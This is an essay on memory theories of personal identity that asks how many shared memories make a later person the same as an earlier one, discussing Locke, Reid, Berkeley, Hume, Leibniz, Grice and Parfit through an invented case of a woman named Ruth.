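# How many shared memories are needed to preserve personal identity

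## What does it mean to ask how many memories make someone the same person?

Personal identity over time is the relation that holds between a person at one time and a person at another when they are the same person. A woman retiring at sixty-five can be the same person as a girl who started school sixty years earlier, even though they look different, want different things and know different people. Philosophers disagree about what makes them the same person. One line of theories, beginning with the English philosopher John Locke in the seventeenth century, holds that it is mainly memory. On this view, the woman is the girl because she remembers what the girl did and felt, or is connected to her by a chain of memories across the years between. Because people forget most of what happens to them, these theories raise the question of how many memories are needed. One might be enough, or it might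 take hundreds, and it is unclear whether someone who keeps only a handful is still the same person.

The question has practical implications. In *Personal Identity*, Noonan (1989) connects personal identity with the hope of surviving death, since believers hope that they themselves will survive, and with responsibility, since people take praise and blame for what they themselves did. But before anyone can say how many memories are needed, they need to clarify some of the question's terms, especially "same" and "enough."

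### One person, or two who are alike

Things are numerically identical when they are one and the same thing, and qualitatively identical when they are exactly alike. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) illustrates the difference with billiard balls. Two white balls may be exactly alike without being numerically identical. If someone paints one of them red, it is no longer qualitatively identical to the ball it was, but it is still numerically the same ball.

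Everyday speech about people mixes the two senses. Friends may say that a man is "not the same person" since his accident. Parfit takes this remark to involve both senses, meaning that the man is numerically the same but his character has changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, people who talk this way presuppose that the man existed before the accident and exists now, and are describing only what sort of person he has become. The question about memory is whether the earlier person still exists.

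Qualitative change may still bear on that question. Parfit mentions a view on which some changes are so great that the person ceases to exist and the resulting person is somebody else. Anyone who sets a minimum number of memories holds a view of this kind, because they think a person can survive forgetting only up to a point.

### What counts as a memory

People say they remember the seven times table, how to do a handstand, and their first day at university. Noonan sorts these into memory of facts, retained abilities and memory of events, and he treats a person's memory of their own experiences and actions as a special case of memory of events. Parfit calls this special case experience memory, and psychologists usually call it episodic memory. It means remembering an event from the inside, as something one lived through.

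Remembering a fact about one's own past is different from remembering the experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) gives the example of someone who remembers that he visited the CN Tower as a child, but only because his parents later told him about it, and who does not remember going. Noonan finds the same contrast in English grammar, where "I remember that" typically introduces a fact and "I remember" followed by an "-ing" verb typically introduces an event.

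Even a vivid and accurate impression can fail to be an experience memory. Parfit says that, in the ordinary sense of the word, a person remembers an experience only if he seems to remember it, he did have it, and the apparent memory depends on it causally in the normal way. He imagines a climber who loses consciousness in a fall. A companion shouted something just before the fall and afterwards tells the climber what it was. Years later, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. Even if he did hear it, his impression comes from the companion's report, so Parfit denies that it is a memory of hearing the shout.

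Counting shared memories means counting direct memory connections, which exist when a later subject remembers an experience that an earlier subject had. A woman who learned a thousand facts about a stranger's childhood from a diary would have no such connection to the stranger, and neither would a pianist who happened to play exactly as the stranger had.

### The case of five memories

Suppose a woman called Ruth has lived an ordinary life and has the usual memories of it. Later, someone remembers five episodes of that life from the inside: Ruth's first morning at school, a fall from a jetty, a quarrel with her sister over a coat, a night on a train, and snow on the day of her father's funeral. This person has none of Ruth's other memories, and none of her plans, opinions, attachments or character. Is she Ruth?

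The word "subject" leaves open whether the later subject is Ruth, but the word "memory" could settle the question by definition. People ordinarily allow that someone remembers only what she herself lived through, so if we grant that the later subject remembers Ruth's fall, we have already granted that she is Ruth. In this case, therefore, "memory" means an apparent memory, from the inside, that matches an experience of Ruth's and derives from it. This weaker sense still excludes plain error. Noonan repeats the standard example of King George IV, who in old age seemed to himself to remember leading troops at Waterloo, a battle he never attended.

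The case also leaves open whose body and brain the later subject has, and how she got the five memories. She could be an old woman in Ruth's own body who has lost all her other memories to illness, a stranger who had the five surgically copied into her brain, or, if such a thing can happen, a child born with them after Ruth's death. All three have the same number of Ruth's memories, so anyone who thinks that the old woman is Ruth and the stranger is not must think that identity depends on something besides that number.

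### Memory as evidence

Suppose that on the day of the quarrel Ruth hid her sister's ring behind a loose brick and told nobody. The later subject, who remembers the quarrel, walks to the wall and takes out the ring. Onlookers will reasonably conclude that she has some real link with Ruth, and perhaps that she is Ruth. Her memory is evidence, much as fingerprints are. A court may rightly conclude from matching prints that the accused is the culprit. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the prints are not what makes him the same person as the culprit, because he could survive without any fingers and someone else could have prints just like his.

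An evidential criterion of identity is a way of telling whether a later subject is an earlier person, while a constitutive criterion states what her being that person consists in. Parfit and Noonan both say they are looking for a constitutive criterion. One memory of a hidden ring may convince an investigator that the subject is Ruth when fifty memories of rain and school dinners would not, since anyone might have guessed those. How many memories should convince him depends on what else he knows and on how easily the subject could have learned the details elsewhere. None of this bears on how many memories, if any, would make her Ruth, because that doesn't depend on whether anyone investigates.

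Noonan still connects the two kinds of criterion in one way. People ordinarily think they know who they and their friends are. He argues that an account of what identity consists in should not make this knowledge impossible or mysterious unless its defender can show that the ordinary opinion is mistaken.

### Three questions in the word "enough"

Philosophers usually state a constitutive criterion as a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) uses a locked front door as an example, which can be extended to illustrate both kinds of condition. If the door is also bolted on the inside and there is no other way in, turning the key is necessary for entering the house without force but not sufficient. If there is no bolt and the back door is open, turning the key is sufficient but not necessary. If there is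 no bolt and no other way in, turning the key is both. A full account of personal identity would likewise give conditions that every case of identity meets and that nothing else meets.

Asking whether five memories are "enough" may mean asking how many direct memories identity requires. That number would be a threshold below which the later subject is not the earlier person. The threshold might also be a share of the earlier person's memories, since five memories are half of ten but almost nothing out of ten thousand. If identity requires a hundred direct memories, a later subject with five is not Ruth, whatever else is true of her. If it requires three, she meets the requirement but may still not be Ruth, because identity may also require something else.

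Or the question may be how many direct memories would suffice. If five suffice, a later subject who has five of Ruth's memories is Ruth, whatever body she has. If a hundred suffice, nothing follows about whether a subject with only five is Ruth, because she might be Ruth on some other ground. Inferring "five will not do" from "a hundred would certainly do" is therefore a mistake, though an easy one to make.

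The number of memories that suffices cannot be smaller than the number required, because anyone with enough memories to be the earlier person must also meet every requirement for being that person. It can be larger, or no number may suffice. Someone who believes that people survive total amnesia will put the required number at zero, but can also believe that no number suffices because copying Ruth's memories into a stranger never turns the stranger into Ruth. The two numbers are equal only if the number of memories alone determines whether someone is the same person.

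Another question is whether memories must connect two stages of a life directly or can do so in steps. It arises because identity is transitive and remembering is not. A relation is transitive if it holds between the first and third of three things whenever it holds between the first and second and between the second and third. Noonan's example is "taller than", since if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, Ann must be taller than Carl. At eighty Ruth may remember a good deal of being fifty, and at fifty she may have remembered a good deal of being twenty, while at eighty she remembers little or nothing of being twenty. Some philosophers therefore allow memory to connect earlier and later stages through a chain of intermediate ones, so that "enough" memories means enough at each step.

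An invented example shows how far this rule departs from a count of direct memories. Suppose each step in the chain must contain at least a hundred direct connections. Ruth at eighty has three hundred connections with herself at fifty, and at fifty she had three hundred with herself at twenty. Only five directly connect her at eighty with herself at twenty. She meets the requirement at both steps, and would do so even without those five. A stranger who receives five memories of Ruth's youth in a single operation fails, because her chain has one step with only five connections. The rule gives opposite results even though both women have five memories of the same years. In Parfit's own theory, each step is a single day, and lasting beliefs, desires and intentions count along with memories. One connection over a day would be too few.

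### The main kinds of answer

Philosophers have given several kinds of answer to what would make the later subject Ruth. On the direct-memory view, which readers often draw from Locke's chapter *Of Identity and Diversity*, remembering even one of Ruth's actions makes her Ruth. On chain theories such as Parfit's, identity requires an unbroken series of stages between Ruth and the later subject, each with enough psychological connections to the one before. On bodily and brain theories, the answer depends on whether she has Ruth's body, is the same living organism, or has enough of Ruth's brain, and her memories carry no weight of their own. Defenders of what Noonan calls the simple view hold that identity is a further fact, such as the persistence of a soul, distinct from everything observable in body or mind, and that memories can only be evidence of it.

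Lastly, the question may have no determinate answer. Parfit gives the example of a lapsed club, some of whose members start meeting again years later under the old name and rules, when nothing in the rules or the law settles whether it is the old club or a new one just like it. He combines this position with his chain theory, arguing that in some cases a person could know every fact about the physical and psychological connections and there would be nothing further to find out.

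## Did Locke think one memory was enough?

Locke came very close to saying that one memory was enough. In *An essay concerning human understanding*, he wrote that if a man once found himself conscious of "any of the actions of Nestor", a king in Homer's story of the Trojan War, he would find himself the same person as Nestor. Being conscious of one action would meet this condition, and Locke sets no other in that sentence. Other passages in the same chapter make it less clear whether the memory would make the man Nestor outright or only the person who did the thing he remembers.

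The chapter is the 27th in the Essay's second book. Boeker writes in *Locke on Relations, Identity, Persons, and Personal Identity* that Locke added it to the second edition of 1694 after the Irish philosopher William Molyneux suggested that he say more about what makes a thing the particular thing it is.

### How far back consciousness reaches

Locke argues in section 7 that one has to settle what kind of thing something is before deciding whether it is the same. He uses "man" to mean a living human animal, which remains the same man as long as one life continues through its changing matter. He uses "person" to mean a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times and places (section 9). In section 15 he imagines a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body and bringing the prince's memories with it. He thinks everyone would see that the result is the same person as the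 prince, though nobody would call him the same man.

Locke holds that consciousness, the awareness that accompanies all thinking, makes someone the same person. According to section 9, a person's identity reaches as far back as he can extend this consciousness to a past action or thought. He extends it, according to section 10, by repeating the idea of the past action with the same consciousness he had of it at first, which is close to experience memory.

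The word "can" matters here because it makes identity depend on what someone is able to recall, whether or not she is recalling it now. Locke concedes in section 10 that even people with the best memories lose sight of one part of their lives while viewing another, that people spend most of their time not thinking about their past, and that in sound sleep they may not think at all. He says none of this affects personal identity. In section 23 he adds that a mind sometimes recovers a memory it had lost for twenty years.

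Distance in time makes no difference either. In section 16 Locke supposes that he remembers seeing Noah's flood in just the way he remembers seeing the Thames overflow last winter. He would then be as sure that he was the one who saw the flood as that he was the one who saw the Thames. He would also be as justly accountable for an action done a thousand years ago as for one done a moment ago.

The Nestor passage, in section 14, is part of an argument about souls. Locke imagines someone now living who has the soul that was once in Nestor. On Locke's view, if this man is conscious of nothing Nestor did, he is no more the same person as Nestor than if his soul had been created with his body. But if he were conscious of one of Nestor's actions, he would be the same person as Nestor.

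Section 20 deals with the opposite situation, in which someone has wholly and irretrievably lost the memory of part of his life. An objector asks whether he is not still the person who did the things he has forgotten. Locke replies that the word "I" misleads the objector, because in this case it stands only for the man. The same man did those things, but if one man can have separate consciousnesses at different times, with no access from one to the other, he is a different person at each of those times. Locke finds the same opinion in the law, which did not punish the sober man for what he did when mad, and in the English habit of saying that someone is "not himself".

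### One action at a time

Taken at face value, these sections imply that a later subject is the person who did a past action if and only if she can remember doing it. Yaffe (2011), in *Locke on Consciousness, Personal Identity and the Idea of Duration*, calls a view of this kind the simple memory theory. He states it in terms of person-stages, where a stage is a person during a short period. Two stages belong to the same person if and only if the later one can remember the experience of the earlier one.

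The rule gives five separate answers for the woman with five of Ruth's memories. She is the person who quarrelled with her sister over a coat, because she remembers the quarrel. She is also the person who fell from the jetty, because she remembers the fall, and her memory of the quarrel contributes nothing to that. If she lost any four of the memories, the fifth would still make her the person who had the experience she remembers.

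The same rule applies to what she has forgotten. Suppose that Ruth broke a neighbour's window at nine, and that at eighty she has ten thousand memories of her life but has lost this one beyond recovery. Locke says in section 24 of the chapter that a part of past existence that someone cannot join by recollection to present consciousness is "no more myself than any other immaterial being". Ruth at eighty is therefore not the person who broke the window, however many other memories she has. As for the quarrel, the woman with five memories is in the same position as a woman with ten thousand, because the rule doesn't set a minimum total.

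In section 14, Locke says that a man who remembers one of Nestor's actions is the same person as Nestor, who did many other things. But in section 24 he says that whatever the man cannot recollect is no part of himself. A reader can reconcile these claims by taking section 14 to mean that the man is the same person as Nestor only with respect to that one action. Section 17 supports this reading, since Locke writes there that a self owns the actions of an earlier being "as far as that consciousness reaches, and no further". But this is an odd way to be the same person as someone, and the best-known objection to Locke relies on this oddity.

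Boeker notes that most interpreters who attribute a memory theory to Locke think remembering some past experiences is enough, though they may add that there must be a sufficient number of them. Locke's chapter gives no such number, and the Nestor sentence is hard to reconcile with requiring more than one memory.

### Other readings of "same consciousness"

Many historians of philosophy now doubt that Locke held the simple memory theory. He says that personal identity consists in "same consciousness", which could mean several things besides remembering.

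It might mean owning an action. In section 26 Locke writes that a person becomes accountable for past actions by owning them and imputing them to himself. Edmund Law's 1769 defence of Locke is an early source of this reading, and Kenneth Winkler has given an influential modern version. One objection is that a criminal could escape accountability by declining to own the crime. Winkler replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*, that owning is not a choice, since people accept what their consciousness reveals to them as theirs. Boeker agrees that ownership matters for responsibility but doubts that it is Locke's account of identity, because Locke could easily have said that identity consists in appropriation and never did. If the reading is right, the woman with Ruth's memories might be the doer of fewer than five things, because she could picture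 the quarrel from the inside and still have no sense that it was hers.

"Same consciousness" might instead mean a single consciousness that continues through time, much as an animal's life does, a comparison Margaret Atherton proposed in 1983. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she objects that the memory reading makes no sense of someone's consciousness at moments when they are not remembering anything. Weinberg, in *The Metaphysical Fact of Consciousness in Locke's Theory of Personal Identity*, argues that Locke sometimes uses "consciousness" to mean a momentary awareness of oneself as perceiving, and sometimes to mean an ongoing self, which exists through the gaps between those moments and which God could observe even when the person has forgotten it. Gordon-Roth (2019), in *Tracing Reid's 'Brave Officer' Objection Back to Berkeley*, concludes that remembering an action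 is a sign that one has the same consciousness as its doer, but is not what makes the consciousness the same.

On this view, Ruth's five memories would be evidence that she is the same person, and a sixth would add a little more. Locke's wording encourages this view, because he says the man "finds himself" the same person as Nestor, which sounds like a discovery. Lex Newman goes further and holds that Locke describes only how people judge that they are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Newman's reading with those that take the whole Essay to be about knowledge.

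Atherton's objection is weaker than it looks, because Locke talks about what a person can recall, and someone absorbed in her work can still recall yesterday. Boeker has a better objection. Locke says that people are conscious of the present and that the same consciousness may continue into the future, and neither of these can be memory. This shows that consciousness is more than memory, but not that anything except memory carries it back to a past action. Sections 20 and 24 are difficult for anyone who thinks something else does. Locke could easily have said that a man who has permanently forgotten part of his life has lost only the memory, and that his consciousness has continued. Instead, he said that the man is not the same person who did the things he has forgotten.

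Yaffe offers a reading between the two. He starts from Locke's claim that people get the idea of duration by noticing their own ideas follow one another. Yaffe suggests that consciousness extends back to an action only if a succession of ideas runs from the action to the present, and the person can derive from it the idea of having existed throughout. Dreamless sleep does not break the succession, because the person notices no gap between the last moment before sleep and the first after it. Yaffe also allows successions to join, so that if a first stage connects in this way with a second, and the second with a third, the first and third belong to the same person, even if the person at the third stage can't directly identify himself with the person at the first. Locke never states this last step, but Yaffe argues that it follows from the rest of Locke's view.

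The simple memory theory fits what Locke says about forgetting better than its rivals do. It fits less well with the passages where he talks of one consciousness moving between substances or continuing for years, and Boeker describes the matter as still in dispute. The rival readings don't give a minimum number of memories either.

### The brave officer

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid took Locke to mean memory by "consciousness", and in 1785 he published a story intended to show that the theory contradicts itself. Gordon-Roth quotes it in full. A boy is flogged at school for robbing an orchard. As a young officer in his first campaign, he captures an enemy standard and still remembers the flogging. Late in life, as a general, he remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging.

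Reid's argument has four steps:

1. The officer remembers the flogging, so the officer is the same person as the boy.
2. The general remembers capturing the standard, so the general is the same person as the officer.
3. Identity is transitive, so the general is the same person as the boy.
4. The general cannot remember the flogging, so the general is not the same person as the boy.

The third and fourth steps contradict each other. The first two depend on the claim that one memory is enough to make someone the earlier person, and the fourth depends on the claim that without a memory he is not that person. Locke's chapter seems to contain both claims, in sections 14 and 20. Someone who held only one of them could tell Reid's story without contradiction.

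A stricter theory that demands more than one shared memory can face the same trouble. The Irish philosopher George Berkeley had already published a case in which the stages of a person's life share much more than that. It appears in *Alciphron*, a dialogue of 1732, where the character Euphranor usually speaks for Berkeley. Euphranor divides a stretch of someone's life into three parts. By the end of the first, the person has acquired a certain number of ideas. During the second, he loses half of these and acquires as many new ones. During the third, he replaces the rest of the original ideas with new ones, while keeping those he acquired in the second.

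If each has a hundred ideas, the person at the end of the second part shares fifty with the person at the end of the first and fifty with the person at the end of the third. The first and third share none. Yet Euphranor argues that they must be the same person, because each is the same as the second. He concludes that personal identity does not consist in consciousness.

Berkeley's point applies to any threshold short of total recall. Suppose that sharing five memories out of a hundred is both necessary and sufficient for being the same person. Ruth has a hundred memories, and each month she loses the oldest and gains a new one. She always shares ninety-nine memories with herself a month earlier, far more than five, so by transitivity she is still the same person after eight years. But by then only four of the original hundred memories are left, so by the same rule she is a different person.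 Raising the threshold to fifty produces the contradiction sooner. Requiring all hundred avoids it, but then Ruth ceases to exist the first time she forgets anything.

Gordon-Roth argues that Berkeley was aiming at Anthony Collins rather than Locke. Collins, an English freethinker, had defended a theory similar to Locke's in a published exchange with the philosopher Samuel Clarke in 1707 and 1708. He had imagined a man who lives forty years as a good Christian, loses every memory to a "distemper", and then lives dissolutely, and he counted this as two persons. Berkeley's discussion opens with a man who loses all consciousness of his past through an accident or "distemper", a word that Locke's Essay does not use, and only then moves to the gradual case. Collins also held that each act of consciousness perishes at once, so only memory can tie a person's past to the present. Gordon-Roth argues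 that if Locke believed in a consciousness that persists by itself, Berkeley's case refutes Collins but not Locke.

She is right that Collins is the easier target. A defender of Locke who gives this response can reject Reid's fourth step, since the general may have the boy's consciousness without remembering the flogging, but must then explain section 20 in some other way. Yaffe's account of joined successions also allows a defender to reject that step, because it lets memory work through a chain. Boeker reports that Galen Strawson and Matthew Stuart instead accept the result, and think the failure of transitivity is a feature of Locke's view, not an objection to it.

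### How much of a life the rule leaves out

Reid's argument relied on one forgotten flogging, but the Scottish philosopher David Hume pointed out in his *Treatise of Human Nature* how few of their past actions people remember at all. He asked who could recall their thoughts and actions on 1 January 1715, or on two other dates. Hardly anyone who has forgotten those days would conclude that someone else lived through them. Hume inferred that memory reveals personal identity more than it produces it. By remembering some events, people learn that their perceptions form a chain of causes and effects, and they then extend the chain over times they have forgotten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Hume thought the identity people ascribe to the mind is a fiction of the imagination, so he was not defending a rival account of what makes people strictly the same.

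Hume's observation is a bigger problem for Locke than Reid's story in one respect. Reid showed that two of Locke's claims conflict, so a Lockean could drop either. Hume's dates are evidence against one in particular, the claim that no one is the doer of what she has irretrievably forgotten. A Lockean can reply that the right prompting might bring back some of these lost days, so they might count as things a person can recall. This reply helps with some of them, but it's implausible that it helps with most.

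The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz also denied that forgetting cuts a person off from the past. In *New Essays Concerning Human Understanding*, his chapter-by-chapter reply to Locke written in 1704, he distinguished two kinds of identity. He held that real identity, which belongs to the soul or substance, consists in the perfect connection between each substance's past and future. He thought every soul keeps some trace of all its earlier impressions, so memory "is not necessary" for an individual to stay the same, nor is it always possible, given how many impressions there are.

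The second kind is personal identity, which matters for morality and depends on how things appear. Leibniz includes outer appearances as well as inner ones, and *Is Leibniz's Theory of 'I' Coherent?* (Heo and Rickless, 2025) quotes a passage in which the outer ones include what appears to other people. *G. W. Leibniz sobre a identidade pessoal nos Novos ensaios* (França Freitas, 2025) lists testimony beside memory among the appearances that produce personal identity for Leibniz. Leibniz thought that if an illness wiped out someone's memory of an interval, the testimony of others could fill the gap, and the person could justly be punished for a deliberate wrong committed during it.

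On Leibniz's view, how much five memories can establish depends on what other people can testify to. Suppose the later subject is an old woman in Ruth's own body, whose neighbours have known her continuously since she was a girl. Their testimony can supply the rest of Ruth's life, so she has the personal identity that Leibniz describes. If she is instead a stranger into whom a surgeon copied the five memories, the people who know her will testify to a quite different life. On the simple memory theory, the two women have an equal claim to be Ruth.

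Locke could accept the neighbours' evidence and deny that it settles the matter. Hearing about the broken window does not make Ruth conscious of breaking it, any more than his companion's account of the shout makes Parfit's climber remember it. In section 22 Locke discusses a man whom a court punishes for something he did while drunk and cannot remember. Witnesses can prove that he did it, but he cannot prove that he has forgotten it, so the court acts justly on the knowledge it has. Locke adds that God, who knows whether the man has forgotten, will not hold anyone responsible for what they know nothing of.

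### Answering for particular actions

Locke's treatment of the drunkard suggests the best reply a Lockean can make to Reid. In section 26, Locke calls "person" a "forensic term", meaning that it is used to assign actions and their merit to agents. On this reading, Locke cares about whether someone is now answerable for a particular past action. The general is answerable for capturing the standard but not for robbing the orchard, although the officer, in his day, was answerable for the robbery. This involves no contradiction, because answerability relates a person to an action. Transitivity needs a relation that can hold between the general and the officer and between the officer and the boy, whereas answerability links the general to the capture of the standard, not to the officer who captured it.

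The reply also makes the Nestor case seem less odd. A man who remembers one of Nestor's deeds would be answerable for that deed but not for the others. It explains why Locke never requires a certain number of memories, since remembering many other things doesn't make anyone answerable for a theft.

Locke defended the consequences of his view. Molyneux objected that people usually choose to get drunk, and that drunkenness is itself a crime and so cannot excuse another. His letter arrived before the second edition went to press, and Locke left the passage as it was. Locke answered that if it were right to punish a man for a crime of which he was truly not conscious, that would overturn his hypothesis. Boeker also quotes the example Locke gave in reply to Molyneux, of a man who drinks himself into a fever and commits a crime in a frenzy lasting perhaps an hour. If it would be unjust to punish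 this man, Locke saw no reason to punish one who did the same thing drunk but without the fever.

Most people would side with Molyneux, at least about the drunkard. But the larger problem with the reply is that it no longer addresses personal identity, which is transitive. Locke begins his own chapter by saying that one thing cannot have two beginnings of existence, which is a claim about things and not about who should answer for what. Weinberg reports that the philosopher J. L. Mackie concluded that Locke has a theory of how people appropriate actions but no theory of personal identity. If so, Locke has not said whether the general and the boy are one person or two.

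Gideon Yaffe, in an earlier essay, proposed that for Locke facts about who is the same person are just facts about whom it is right to punish or reward for which acts. Weinberg objects that many thoughts and actions have no moral character, so a self defined this way would have gaps in its existence. She also raises a problem about divine judgement, which Locke took seriously. People forget much of what they have done, so if their own awareness fixes who they are, God has nothing objective to consult when deciding what they deserve. Locke may be answering this problem in section 26, where he says that all persons will have the right consciousness on the day of judgement. That would mean people regain their lost memories before they are judged.

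Ruth's five memories show how narrow the reply is. Her first morning at school, the fall from the jetty, the night on the train and the snow at the funeral are mostly things that happened to her, with little to praise or blame. Only the quarrel is clearly something she could be held responsible for. The later subject might owe Ruth's sister an apology for it, but owe her nothing for an unkind letter that Ruth wrote the same evening and the later subject does not remember.

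## Can a chain of memories do what direct memories cannot?

Whether Ruth at eighty and the girl who quarrelled are one person is a separate question from who should apologise for the quarrel. To answer it, a memory theory needs a relation that connects people to years they have forgotten, and a chain of memories might do this. In Reid's story, the general remembers being the officer, who remembered being the boy, so the chain makes the general and the boy one person and removes the contradiction. It remains unclear how many memories each step needs, which could be one or several hundred.

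### Grice's series of states

The English philosopher H. P. Grice built a theory of this kind in *Personal Identity* (1941). He asked whether anyone could defend the idea of a "pure ego", a self distinct from all its experiences, and then defended a version of the rival view that selves are logical constructions. On that view, one can translate statements about a person into statements about experiences and the relations between them.

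Grice's basic unit is the total temporary state. *The Lockean Memory Theory of Personal Identity*, an article in a student journal, quotes him defining this as "all the experiences any one person is having at a given time". On the night train Ruth hears the wheels, feels cold and thinks about her sister, and these experiences make up one state. For Grice, a person is a series of such states linked by memory.

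In Grice's first formulation, each state contains a memory of something in the state before it. Few lives would meet that condition, since people aren't remembering anything much of the time. Under his final wording, which the blog post *grice himself* (2017) reproduces, a state can belong to the series if it would, "given certain conditions", contain a memory of any earlier state. A state with no memory of anything earlier can also belong if some later state would contain a memory of it.

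Grice adds that no group of states in the series may be independent of all the rest. Without this condition, Ruth's states and her sister's would form a single series, because each of Ruth's states has a memory link with another of her own, and the same is true of her sister's. The condition rules this out because no memory links Ruth's states to her sister's.

This analysis requires no more than one memory at each link, but that memory establishes much more than it would on the simple memory theory. If the later subject remembers the fall from the jetty, her present states belong to the same series as the fall, and therefore to the same series as everything else Ruth did, including the unkind letter she has forgotten. That one memory is enough for her to be Ruth, so her other four memories are unnecessary.

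If she is a stranger with a past of her own, memory links her to that past as well as to Ruth's, so the two pasts join into one series. The stranger and Ruth would then have been the same person as girls, even if they were in different schools at the same moment. Grice could appeal to the ordinary sense of "remember" and deny that the stranger remembers the fall, but this assumes that she is not Ruth, which the analysis was supposed to establish.

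### Parfit's rule for a single day

Parfit at first required no more of each link than Grice had. In his 1973 essay *Later selves and moral principles*, he defined continuity as a chain of direct relations between an experience and the memory of it, an intention and the later action, or different expressions of a lasting character trait. Someone who cannot remember an earlier day still has continuity of memory with it if, on every day in between, he remembered the day before. Parfit set no minimum for how much the person must remember.

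*Reasons and Persons* adds one. Like Hume, Parfit points out that people forget things they did, such as putting on a shirt that morning. So he replaces direct memory with three relations, each of which he defines in terms of the one before:

- Psychological connectedness is the holding of particular direct connections, such as memories, intentions carried out, and beliefs or desires that last.
- Strong connectedness is the holding of enough direct connections.
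- Psychological continuity is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

Parfit's Psychological Criterion says that someone today is the same person as someone in the past if and only if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not "branched", meaning that one earlier person is continuous with two or more later ones. Identity consists in nothing beyond these facts. The narrow version of the criterion requires the normal cause, which includes the survival of the person's brain. The wide version accepts any reliable cause, and the widest accepts any cause at all. Under either of these two versions, Parfit would survive if a machine destroyed his body and built an exact replica on Mars.

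He says that a person today and a person yesterday might have several thousand direct connections or only one, and that with only one they would not be the same person. Enough direct connections must hold over every day. Because connectedness comes in degrees, he thinks nobody can plausibly define precisely how many are enough. But he claims that there are enough if the number over any day is "at least half" the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person.

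That last claim is a sufficient condition, but it is easy to misread as a minimum, partly because Parfit gives no other figure. If the normal number is 1,000, he says that 500 connections are enough and that one is too few, but not whether 499, 300 or 50 would be enough.

The normal number is also lower than it may sound. Parfit seems to mean the number that nearly everyone has over every day, including dull and forgetful days. If people usually have 3,000 connections from one day to the next, but most people have some days with only 1,000, then the number to halve is 1,000. This still assumes that someone could count the connections, and Parfit does not explain how.

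### Six hundred out of a thousand

Suppose the normal number is 1,000 and Ruth has 1,000 memories, beliefs, desires and intentions on any day. Each one she still has the next day is a direct connection. An illness now makes her forget and change unusually fast. Call her A on Monday, B on Tuesday and C on Wednesday. B keeps 600 of A's 1,000 and gains 400 new ones. C keeps 600 of B's 1,000 and again gains 400 new ones.

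How many of A's thousand C still has depends on which 400 Ruth lost on the second night. If she had acquired all of them on Tuesday, C still has 600 of A's. If they all came from A, C has only 200. In that case A and B are strongly connected, and so are B and C, but A and C fall well short of the 500 that would guarantee strong connectedness.

This does not quite prove that strong connectedness is not transitive, because Parfit never says that 200 memories are too few, but adding another day does. On Thursday, D keeps 600 of C's thousand memories and loses the other 400, including the last 200 from Monday. D is strongly connected to C but has no direct connection to A. Even one connection would be too few, so A and D are not strongly connected, wherever the threshold falls between one and 500. Parfit finds the same failure of transitivity in ordinary life, since he has few memories of any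 day twenty years ago.

Psychological continuity does not fail in this way, because a chain from Monday to Tuesday and a chain from Tuesday to Thursday together make a chain from Monday to Thursday. If the illness provides the right kind of cause for each link and nobody else is continuous with A, then A and D are the same person even though they share no memory, belief or desire.

Conversely, the stranger who receives five of Ruth's memories in one operation shares more with Ruth than D shares with A, but may still not be Ruth, because the only step between them contains just five connections. Parfit does not say that five are too few, but they are only one per cent of the number he guarantees is enough. Someone who agrees that one memory would not turn the stranger into Ruth also has little reason to think that four more would.

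Parfit counts the connections between one time and another, and the five memories come from five different occasions, so the stranger has fewer than five connections with Ruth at most points in Ruth's life. The stranger has only one connection with Ruth on her first morning at school, since the other four episodes had not happened yet. If the funeral came last, the stranger has five connections with Ruth on that day, because Ruth had by then lived through all five episodes.

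Whether the old woman in Ruth's own body is still Ruth depends on how fast she lost her other memories. If it took ten years, and every morning she had at least 600 of the previous day's thousand memories, she is Ruth, and she would still be Ruth if she lost the last five as well. If she lost all but those five in one night, the chain has a step with only five connections and she is probably not Ruth, even though she may be indistinguishable by the end from the woman who lost her memories gradually.

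The rule also gives no answer for a patient like Ruth. Suppose illness has left her with only 300 memories, beliefs and desires, and she keeps all of them from each day to the next. She has fewer than 500 connections, because Parfit bases the threshold on how many connections other people have, not on what she had the day before. It would be strange to say that she fails to survive the night when she loses nothing overnight, which is a good reason not to treat Parfit's sufficient condition as a necessary one.

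### Why not one memory a day?

Parfit asserts without argument that a single connection is too few, but an example can support the claim. Suppose Ruth loses everything each night except one memory of the day before, and wakes with a new character, new plans and a new set of apparent memories. By the end of a week there have been seven wholly different personalities, each with one memory from the one before. A rule that requires only one memory per step counts them all as one person who has survived the week, though it is hard to say what the chain has preserved.

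A one-memory rule also connects too many people. The stranger with five of Ruth's memories is linked to Ruth and, far more strongly, to her own earlier self. If one memory is enough, she is the same person as both, and since identity is transitive, Ruth and the stranger's earlier self were the same person. Gustafsson (2018), in *Non-branching personal persistence*, observes that Parfit's ban on branching rules out one person dividing into two but not two people merging into one. Once Ruth is dead, the ban doesn't stop the stranger from being Ruth, so the requirement of enough connections has to rule that out.

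### Is there anything special about half?

Gustafsson reports in a footnote to *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* that Anthony Brueckner, who discussed Parfit's theory in *Parfit on what matters in survival* (1993), found it hard to see why half the normal number of connections should have any special significance. Gustafsson agrees, and adds that Parfit's only reason for requiring strong connectedness is that there must be enough connections over every day, which does not explain why half would be enough.

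Parfit can accept most of this. He says that nobody can define the amount precisely, and he needs only a figure that is safely large. Sixty per cent would have worked as well. The objection would be much more damaging if survival required at least half, because then a person with 500 connections would survive the night and a person with 499 would not, and Parfit would have to explain why one belief or memory made the difference.

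Parfit's rule allows a later subject to be strongly connected to two separate people at once. He says that "at least half" of the connections is enough, so a subject who took 500 of her thousand connections from Ruth and 500 from Ruth's sister would be strongly connected to both. A defender might try to deal with the stranger by requiring more than half, since only one earlier person could then meet the requirement. Parfit doesn't use this argument, and it would change his rule by raising the threshold and by making it necessary, when he says only that it is sufficient.

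So Brueckner's doubt partly remains. Someone who keeps 990 of a thousand connections overnight seems to have kept enough, but it is not obvious that someone who keeps only 500 has, and Parfit offers no argument that they have. Gustafsson also objects that a threshold makes sense for identity, which is all or nothing, but much less sense for whatever justifies concern about one's own future, which plausibly comes in degrees.

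### Can forgetting change when someone began?

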